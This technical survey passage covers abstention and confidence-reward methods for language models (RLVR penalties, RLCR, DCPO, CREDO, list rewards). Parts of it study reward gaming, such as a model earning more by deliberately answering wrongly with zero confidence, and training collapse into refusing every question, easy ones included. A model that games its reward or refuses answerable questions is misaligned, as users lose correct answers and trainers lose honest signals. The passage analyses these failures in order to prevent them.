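Kalai and colleagues tested whether a scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces errors. In this method, a model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They ran it on all of SimpleQA with four frontier models of late 2025. In the table, the arrows run from results without the check to results with it. The prompt stated no scoring rule for the first two columns, and for the last it stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

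| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty, the check raised every score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did.

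At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, and would have scored higher by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the method improved scores when the stated penalty was zero. For that case they used a version that picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so the improvement doesn't show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

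The check also requires the model's answers to vary. A model that answers the pint question 60/40 gives two matching answers 52% of the time and abstains otherwise. At a penalty of 3, abstaining improves its score from −0.92 to −0.44. A model that reward training has pushed to always answer 16 never gets mismatched answers, so it never abstains and scores −0.60.

It is unclear how much of the problem scoring rules explain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them empirically. Their experiment shows that accuracy would count against one useful method, but not that developers have rejected such methods for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower accuracy and abstained often. The incentive is more direct in RLVR, where the grade is often the reward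 itself.

### Calibration and falsehoods

A calibrated base model must make some errors even if its training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove this by using the language model as a classifier. It takes an equal mix of true statements from the text and random errors, and accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Any error that passes this test is also one that the model sometimes writes. This leads to

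$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the single-threshold measure of calibration: the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training text give to the statements above the threshold.

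Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them, and each has 364 wrong alternatives. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely be wrong about capital cities, which appear many times.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Poor calibration here means a large $\delta$, the mismatch between a model's output and its training text, rather than overconfidence. Suppose the text always answers birthday questions with a date. A model that always replies "I don't know" about people who are absent from the text gives probability 1 to a reply that never occurs there. Its $\delta$ is 1, the largest possible value, even though it says nothing false.

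That model can still state its confidence accurately. If pressed for a date, it could name one and add that it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which would be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense. Kalai and colleagues distinguish the two senses of calibration, and point out that a model could give only wrong answers and have no calibration error, as long as it stated 0% confidence in each.

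A poor match with the text is no virtue in itself, either. A model that always answers 16 also departs from a text that says 16 only 60% of the time, and it misinforms every Briton. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it treats every reply to a prompt as either valid or an error, while "16" is right for some askers and wrong for others.)

### Do models follow a stated rule?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which went as high as 100. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet the models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark on which their average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94%. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

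Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, counting a reply as an abstention whenever the model's stated confidence was too low. This improved the scores of all ten models listed for that benchmark at penalties of 10 or more. But no score rose above zero, so abstaining every time would still have been better. The models failed to act on their stated confidence, which was also too high.

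A model can abstain often without following the threshold it is given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, whereas models following the threshold would have abstained at least as often as before.

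Moon also looked for decisions that no consistent belief could explain, such as declining a question at a threshold of 50% and answering it at 75%. In the worst case, a model did this on 40% of questions. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct, the models barely used the threshold. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.04.

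Applying the threshold outside the model worked better at first. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probability using labelled questions, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. But the adjustment didn't always carry over to other questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia dataset and applied it to another, the score at the 75% threshold was lower than the score for always abstaining.

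These were small models, and the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. Still, a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model adjusts to that penalty.

### Training models to abstain

A trainer can also put the penalty into the reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) modifies RLVR to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-L$ for a wrong answer. It suggests setting $L$ to about 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining instead, and reports that moderate values cut wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models.

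The penalty determines the threshold. *TIAR* (2026) points out that TruthRL, a widely cited method, uses a penalty of 1 and therefore a threshold of 50% for every question. On the pint question, a model trained successfully with that reward would still answer 16 to everyone.

Training can also produce a model that abstains on every question. *KARL* (2026) reports this with a penalty of 1. Early in training, many groups of sampled replies contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining was the best reply in every such group, so each update made it more common, and the model never recovered.

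Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why recovery is so hard. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question, $v$ the log-odds of answering, $v_0$ their value in the reference model, and $m = q - L(1-q)$ the expected score of an answer. With a KL penalty, the slope of the objective in $v$ is

$$p(1-p)\,[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,].$$

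If the model could adjust $v$ separately for each question, it would learn to refuse only where $m$ is negative. But questions share parameters, so a strong gradient toward refusing hard questions also makes the model refuse easy ones. Once $p$ is close to zero on every question, the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the gradients from both the reward and the KL penalty, and further training does almost nothing to restore the answers. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number to zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

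Che and colleagues showed this collapse into refusal in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on a mix of questions where answering everything loses points. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, yet it still got at least 94% of them right when forced to answer. When they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and began to recover only after more than 6,000 updates. The result depends on the training mix, and other researchers have reported fewer errors without the collapse at a penalty of 1.

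GRPO also adds a distortion. Suppose the penalty is 3 and a model has almost stopped answering the pint question, so that a group of 16 replies contains one answer, "16", and 15 abstentions. The reward for that answer is 1 or −3. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns these rewards into advantages of +3.87 and −3.87, so the advantages no longer depend on the size of the penalty. Since "16" is right 60% of the time, the average push is 0.77 in favour of answering, although answering loses 0.6 points on average. When answers are more common, the push reverses. Training therefore tends to settle on answering occasionally, at a rate that depends on the group size, even though the best policy is never to answer.

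#### A logarithmic reward for abstention

Che and colleagues' remedy is to train a confidence report and apply the threshold only when people use the model. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, keep abstention as something the model learns to do, but change the objective. With a reward of $c$ for abstaining, they maximize

$$(1-c)\ln P(\text{right}) + c\,\ln P(\text{not wrong}).$$

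Both logarithms fall without limit as their probabilities approach zero, which creates a strong push away from always answering wrongly or always abstaining. The formula is TailRL's objective applied to three possible rewards.

In a maze where the agent could head for the goal or retreat to an easily reached safe square, ordinary policy-gradient training collapsed to always retreating at every tested reward of 0.3 or more, while training with the new objective did not. Arora and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt. On AIME problems, switching from the setting where the model always attempts an answer to the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the share of correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

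The skill carried over to AbstentionBench, a collection that includes underspecified questions from other fields. The model's score for abstaining on the right questions rose from 0.47 to 0.68, out of 1, as the instructions called for more caution.

The logarithms can make the policy guess on aliased inputs when abstaining would earn more. Suppose the training data contains many copies of the pint question, each with a single stored answer, 16 or 20. For any $c$ up to 0.5, the best policy under this objective is the 60/40 split with no abstentions. At $c = 0.75$, it answers 16 on 33% of samples, answers 20 on 18% and abstains on the other 48%. That earns an average reward of 0.64, whereas always abstaining would earn 0.75. The policy still guesses because the objective prevents collapse partly by keeping every stored answer in use.

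### Abstaining when both answers are known

A confidence threshold does not distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. A model that has only partly learned the date of a battle can have a 60% chance of being right, and so can a model that has learned both pint sizes but lacks the asker's country. At a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, both should abstain. "I don't know" is accurate for the date and withholds little of value, but for the pint it withholds two facts that would give every asker the right number.

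A grader that accepted "16 in the US, 20 in the UK" would score it 1 whatever the penalty, while abstaining would score 0 and a bare guess at most 0.6. A grader with only 16 in its answer key might mark the same reply wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately simplify by sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and that benchmarks should also have a way to score hedged replies such as "I would guess".

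## Rewards for stating a confidence

A model that replies "16, and I'm 60% sure" to everyone who asks the pint question gives a fixed answer but still reports accurately how often that answer is right. Ordinary RLVR gives the model no reason to state its confidence, because the reward depends only on the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

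### Correctness minus squared error

Under RLCR, the model reasons, writes an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score. A right answer with a stated confidence of 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

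$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the model's best confidence is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

| Reply to the pint question | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| "16", stating 60% | 0.36 |
| "16", stating 90% | 0.27 |
| "16", stating 100% | 0.20 |
| "20", stating 40% | 0.16 |
| Either of the two honest replies, at 60/40 | 0.28 |
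| A deliberately wrong answer, stating 0% | 0 |

RLCR therefore favours a fixed answer, as RLVR does. The model's uncertainty appears in its stated confidence, and its answers don't need to vary.

### Rewards that a model can game

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem a safe substitute for the Brier score. A right answer would then earn $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. For "16" at 60%, the expected reward is

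$$0.6\,(1 + \ln 0.6) + 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx -0.07.$$

Under the logarithmic rule, a model still earns the most by stating its true confidence in whatever answer it gives, but the most likely answer is no longer always the best one to give. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer, such as "banana", and states a confidence of 0% earns $\ln 1 = 0$. This is more than it can expect to earn from its best guess when that guess has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

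Dropping the correctness term causes the same problem with the Brier score. The best honest reply to the pint question then earns −0.24, which is less than the 0 earned by answering "banana" with 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one, both with continuous derivatives. A model can't gain by giving a worse answer if three conditions hold:

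1. The ratios $f'(q)/(q-1)$ and $g'(q)/q$ are equal at every $q$.
2. This common ratio is never positive.
3. As $q$ approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make the true probability the best confidence to state. They also mean that stating a higher confidence $p$ never reduces the reward $f(p)$ for a right answer and never raises the reward $g(p)$ for a wrong one. When $p$ is the true probability, the expected reward is $p f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$, and its slope in $p$ is $f(p) - g(p)$. This slope never decreases as $p$ rises, so if it isn't negative at $p = 0$, the expected reward never falls as the answer becomes more likely to be right.

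Under RLCR, a right answer stated with confidence $p$ earns $2p$ more than a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. This gap is never negative, but it falls to zero at $p = 0$. Doubling the weight on the squared error would make the gap −1 at $p = 0$, and a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would then earn more than the best guess whenever that guess was less than 50% likely to be right. With the logarithmic rule, the gap falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness can offset it.

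Damani and colleagues conclude that the scoring rule has to be bounded, but Tan and colleagues show that this is necessary only if the bonus for a right answer is constant. For a stated confidence $q$, one of their safe rewards gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches 100%. If "16" is right 60% of the time, the average reward for answering "16" with 60% confidence is 0.23.

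The conditions also connect stated confidence to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Training a model to abstain uses a single threshold. Stating 60% confidence is like taking an exam at every threshold, answering when the threshold is below 60% and abstaining otherwise. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the scores from such exams always gives a reward that a model can't game. If the exam with threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, the average is exactly RLCR's reward.

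### Giving up on hard questions

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic version on a guessing game with five options. The model saw up to five random draws and could either predict the next one or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic rule it almost always chose the invalid answer, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score it guessed right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

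The same can happen on more realistic questions. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed two paragraphs at random from each question, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. This is how often the trained models were right:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
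|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with squared error counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Counting the squared error twice lowered accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. At the end of training, the model answered one question with a company's name in all eight samples, at 60% or 70% confidence. On another, it gave replies such as "Unknown" or "Not provided" in all eight samples, at 0% confidence.

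The damage done by a gameable reward depends on the data. The logarithmic version lowered the accuracy of Tan and colleagues' model by only one percentage point on ordinary HotpotQA questions, but it reduced accuracy to almost nothing on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Setting a minimum on the confidence the model can state, and giving the logarithmic term less weight, prevented the problem.

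Even RLCR's reward does little to encourage attempts at very hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average in ordinary RLVR but only 0.0025 under RLCR, so training hardly favours it over giving up. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same questions with each reward, and it declined 25% of the hard ones after training with RLCR's reward and 6% after training on correctness alone. Its accuracy on the hard questions was 18.9% with RLCR's reward and 21.3% with correctness alone.

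### What RLCR achieved

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, of which a third included both relevant paragraphs, a third included one and a third included neither. They trained another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each version on similar questions and on five or six datasets from other fields.

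| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other fields | Calibration error, other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

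The base model's figures are for the HotpotQA comparison. RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy, but an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar material is still large. Outside HotpotQA, the model's confidences in different answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%. For example, it might say "16, 70% sure" in one sample and "20, 60% sure" in another.

The reward caused most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

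An alternative is to leave the RLVR model unchanged and train a second model to predict when the first is right. This worked nearly as well on familiar questions, with an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 in mathematics. It did somewhat worse in other fields, with errors of 0.24 and 0.33, and it also requires running two large models.

RLCR also produced lower calibration error than RLVR in two other models trained on HotpotQA. The error was 0.09 rather than 0.38 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, and 0.23 rather than 0.36 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was within a percentage point of RLVR's for both models.

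Average calibration can be misleading. The RLVR model stated 85% to 100% confidence on almost every question, so it happened to look well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions where every method scored about 90%.

### Separating the answer from the confidence

Three later comparisons, all using Qwen3-8B on mathematics, disagree about how RLCR affects accuracy. Ma and colleagues, who had tracked the rise in confidence under plain GRPO, found RLCR 0.9 percentage points less accurate than GRPO on average when both models had to state a confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was 2.4 points less accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was 1.2 points more accurate than RLVR. On the 2024 AIME alone, Ma and colleagues measured a larger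 loss, from 40.0% for GRPO to 32.8% for RLCR, but that exam has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals. An overconfident model's more confident replies are usually its more accurate ones. Training can lower the model's average confidence by making those replies rarer, which also lowers its accuracy.

The question whose three possible answers are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time shows how this could happen under RLCR. Suppose the model states 100% with the first answer and 30% with the second. Their expected rewards are 0 and 0.09, so training makes the second answer more common, although it is right less often. Once the model learned to state 50% with the first answer, that answer would earn 0.25 and training would favor it instead. But by then the model might rarely give it. Damani and colleagues'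 proof still holds, because it describes the best policy, not how the policy changes during training.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, gives the two parts of a reply separate rewards:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
2. The reasoning and answer earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The confidence earns minus its absolute distance from a target. The target is a mix of this reply's correctness and the share of right answers in the whole group of replies to that prompt.
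4. Each reward updates only the tokens it belongs to, so a badly chosen number can't make a good answer less likely.

On the 2024 AIME, DCPO's accuracy was 41.6%. Its calibration error was 0.19, compared with 0.22 for RLCR and 0.52 for GRPO. Across five sets of problems, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 57.3% and 0.26 without the separation. Fan and colleagues also found DCPO more accurate than GRPO in their mathematics tests, but its calibration error was slightly worse, at 0.217 compared with 0.199.

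The absolute distance in step 3 may be part of the reason. Tan and colleagues point out that it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model always answers 16, and each copy of the pint question in the training data has one stored answer. All the replies in a group are then right together or wrong together, so the target is 1 for 60% of the copies and 0 for the rest. The expected distance is

$$0.6\,(1-q) + 0.4\,q = 0.6 - 0.2\,q,$$

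which is smallest at $q = 1$. DCPO would therefore train the model to say that it is 100% sure. Mathematics problems conceal this flaw to some extent, because a model usually gets some replies in a group right and others wrong, which produces targets between 0 and 1.

The squared error can go wrong in the same way if the trainer uses standard GRPO. Suppose every reply in a group gives the answer 16, half with a stated confidence of 60% and half with 70%. The 70% replies receive 0.07 more reward than the others if the stored answer is 16, and 0.13 less if it is 20. On average this favours 60%, as it should. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large. The gain happens more often, so the stated confidence drifts upwards. Damani and colleagues left out this division, while Wang and colleagues' description of RLCR includes it. Such differences could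 explain some of the disagreement between papers.

### A few favourite numbers

A stated confidence is useful for filtering answers only if it varies with their quality. Fan and colleagues found that models trained with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO stated only a few different confidence values, and that right and wrong answers often shared the same one. On programming problems, half of all answers under DCPO received the highest value, so no cut-off could separate the better answers in that half from the worse.

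They blame having the model write the number as ordinary text, which it has to sample. Suppose the answer "16" is right 60% of the time, and the model states 50% and 70% equally often. The average stated confidence is correct, but the expected squared error is 0.25, whereas stating 60% every time would give 0.24. Training therefore discourages variation in the number for any one reply. That alone wouldn't make different questions share a number, but the sampled text also provides a weak training signal, because the reward measures how good the sampled number was without directly indicating which way to move it.

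CREDO, Fan and colleagues' alternative, takes the confidence from the model's token probabilities:

1. The model writes an answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, then reaches a slot for its confidence.
2. Two reserved tokens stand for high and low confidence. The confidence $c$ is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of the two, so it can take any value between 0 and 1.
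3. The trainer moves $c$ directly toward a target by reducing the squared difference. The target is halfway between the correctness of the reply and the share of right answers in its group.
4. Ordinary policy gradients train the answer and the analysis, with separate rewards.
5. Replies whose outcome was far from $c$ count for more in training the answer, because the model has more to learn from confident mistakes and unexpected successes.

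For a model that always answers 16, the squared difference is smallest at $c = 0.6$, so CREDO avoids the problem with DCPO's absolute distance. But CREDO's mixed target introduces another bias. Suppose a model solves a problem on half its attempts and can tell perfectly which ones succeeded. With eight replies in a group, the expected squared difference is smallest at $c = 0.78$ for correct replies and $c = 0.22$ for wrong ones, when $c$ should be 1 and 0.

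The mathematics results are averages over seven test sets. The last column gives the number of different cut-offs a developer could use to decide which answers to keep.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Usable cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 21 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 15 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 22 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 372 |

In the half of each method's answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.8% of DCPO's and 95.2% of RLCR's. CREDO's finer confidence scale explains only part of this advantage. Fan and colleagues calculated a continuous confidence for the other methods from the probabilities of the digits they might have written. This improved the ranking of answers but left calibration error well above CREDO's.

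In a single run, a simpler method, which attached a separate predictor to a GRPO model, came close to CREDO in mathematics, with a calibration error of 0.106 against 0.094. The gap was larger in programming, at 0.125 against 0.052, and CREDO was more accurate in both fields. One practical drawback is that CREDO's confidence is not part of the text. The model writes only a token for "high" or "low", so someone asking about pints would see "60%" only if the developer chose to display it.

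### Habits from before the training

Wang and colleagues trace the bunching to a stage before models are trained to state their confidence. They sampled replies to mathematics problems from three models at that stage. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated confidence was high even for wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning is slow to change such a habit, because the push toward a stated confidence, like the push toward an answer, is proportional to how often the model already gives it. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 99 of every 100 replies to the pint question and 60% in the other. Stating 60% earns more reward, but the push toward it is about 25 times weaker than if the model used the two numbers equally often.

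After RLCR training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The training improved overall calibration by changing how often the model stated each of the few confidence values it used most, but did not make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning:

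1. Sample 50 replies to each question and calculate the share that are right.
2. Give each reply a target confidence halfway between that share and its own correctness. If 60% of the replies are right, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones 30%.
3. Replace the confidence written in each reply with its target, and select equal numbers of replies for every target value. Otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
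4. Train the model to predict the confidence in all of these replies, but the reasoning and answer only in the right ones.

Running RLCR after this training, rather than alone, reduced calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and raised accuracy by about two percentage points on both. CalibSFT also improved calibration for the four other methods tested, including DCPO. The supervised stage alone reached an error of 0.142 on mathematics, about the same as RLCR alone, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

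Sampling 50 replies measures how much the model's answers vary, not how much the askers vary. If the model always answers 16 to the pint question, all of its replies are right for a copy whose stored answer is 16, and none are right for a copy with a different stored answer. The supervised stage would then teach it to write "100%" sometimes and "0%" at other times. It would have to learn to write "60%" from the reinforcement learning that follows.

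A model can also misuse the scale. In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, the stated confidence stayed at about 10 out of 100 for hundreds of updates, even though the written analysis often expressed high confidence. They suspect that the model treated 10 as the maximum, and that training reinforced the mistake because lower numbers earned more reward at first. Most of these runs behaved normally when repeated.

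### What "60% sure" leaves out

Suppose training works perfectly and the model tells everyone "16, and I'm 60% sure". This is better than a bare "16", but 60% is an average over two groups, and the answer is right for all the Americans and wrong for all the Britons. Users know which group they belong to, so they could have settled the doubt at once if the model had said it was about their country.

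A stated confidence doesn't show whether the model lacks context from the user or only half remembers a fact. Someone who asks how many fluid ounces are in a pint and reads "60% sure" might search for the answer, when they only needed to mention that they were in Leeds. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't distinguish between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

The written analysis in RLCR could give the reason. One version of the prompt includes instructions to point out ambiguities in the question and approaches that might lead to other answers, so the model might well mention the British pint. It also includes an instruction not to suggest fixes for the response. The reward depends only on the answer and the number, so an analysis that names the British pint gets no more reward than a vague one that ends in the same 60%. In the mathematics runs, the analyses remained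 generic and seldom referred to particular steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues made them more specific by first training the model on 500 analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1.

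## Listing several answers or asking what was meant

If someone in Leeds asks how many fluid ounces are in a pint, a model can give the right number by answering "16 in the US, 20 in the UK" or by first asking "Which country are you in?" Neither approach requires randomness, but a reward that checks one short answer does little to teach a model either one. Researchers have therefore rewarded whole lists of answers or whole conversations instead.

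### Rewarding a list

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, prompt a model to write $K$ different answers in one reply and reward it for the number that are right:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*].$$

Here $Y^*$ is the set of answers in the answer key, and each term is 1 if answer $a_i$ is in $Y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The method is called multi-answer reinforcement learning. With $K = 1$, it is ordinary RLVR. With $K > 1$ and only one answer in the key, the reward is 1 if any listed answer is correct, so it is a form of pass@k.

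A list does better than independent samples because the model can condition each item on the earlier ones and avoid repeats. Two independent samples include the right pint size at most 76% of the time, but "16, 20" always includes it. For the question whose three answers are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, two independent samples include the right answer at most 61% of the time, and a list of the top two includes it 80% of the time. The expected reward of a list is the sum of the probabilities of its items, so the best policy always lists the $K$ most likely answers and gains nothing by randomizing.

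The answers have to differ for this to work. If repeats counted, "16, 16" would earn 2 points when the asker is American and none otherwise, an average of 1.2, while "16, 20" would always earn 1. Puri and colleagues therefore add a reward for lists without repeats. This requires deciding when two answers are the same. They count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In one example they print, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits, and two of the three listed programs use the same method of turning both numbers into text and comparing the lengths.

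The trainer also fixes the length of the list. A model required to give three answers has to include one wrong answer to the pint question and two to "How many fluid ounces are in a US pint?"

### Lists compared with repeated samples

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on three kinds of task. In the first, a short description of a patient fits several diagnoses. The second uses HotpotQA questions with one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. The third consists of short programming exercises, which many different programs can solve. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary RLVR and drew three separate samples, and they also asked that single-answer model to write a list. The table gives the average number of correct answers in a set of three:

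| Task | Single-answer model, three samples | Single-answer model, asked for a list | Model trained on lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Missing context | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

The model trained on lists did best on every task, but on the questions with missing context, more than half of the improvement came from just asking for a list. The 0.17 for three tries on those questions also looks too low, because the single-answer model was right on 19% of single tries, and three tries should include the right answer at least that often.

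The accuracy of the first answer alone fell from 0.50 to 0.42 on diagnosis, stayed at 0.19 with missing context, and rose from 0.29 to 0.49 on programming. On diagnosis, the single-answer model also dropped to 0.42 when asked for a list, so the loss seems to come from the list format rather than the new training. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers ("20, 16" earns as much as "16, 20"), and a user who reads only the first item may be worse off. The gain on programming is less impressive than the rise from 0.29 to 0.49 suggests, because the model already scored 0.34 when asked for a list before any of this training.

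Three diagnoses took 677 tokens in a list and 1,191 in separate samples, because separate samples repeat much of the same reasoning. Ten lists of three also contained more distinct answers, about eight on average, than 30 samples from the single-answer model, which contained about four.

### A confidence for each item

Puri and colleagues also extend RLCR, which rewards a single answer with a stated confidence, to lists. The model gives each answer $a_i$ a confidence $q_i$, and the trainer subtracts the average squared error, or multi-answer Brier score, from the reward for the list:

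$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*]\big)^2.$$

The answer "16 (60%), 20 (40%)" earns 0.76 on average. Stating 50% for both would earn 0.75, and stating 100% for 16 and 0% for 20 would earn 0.60, so honest confidences again earn the most.

Averaging the error over the list also raises the expected reward for attempting hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right adds 0.0025 to the expected reward under single-answer RLCR, but about 0.034 as one of three items in a list. When a question has only one right answer, a format rule stops the confidences from adding up to more than 100%, so a list can't give 70% to the answer 16 and 60% to the answer 20.

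Puri and colleagues measure the calibration of whole lists by comparing the stated chance that a list contains a right answer with how often such lists do. If only one answer can be right, the stated chance is the sum of the confidences.

| Task | Whole list, trained on correctness only | Whole list, trained with confidences | Top answer, single-answer RLCR | Top answer, list with confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
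| Diagnosis | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Missing context | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

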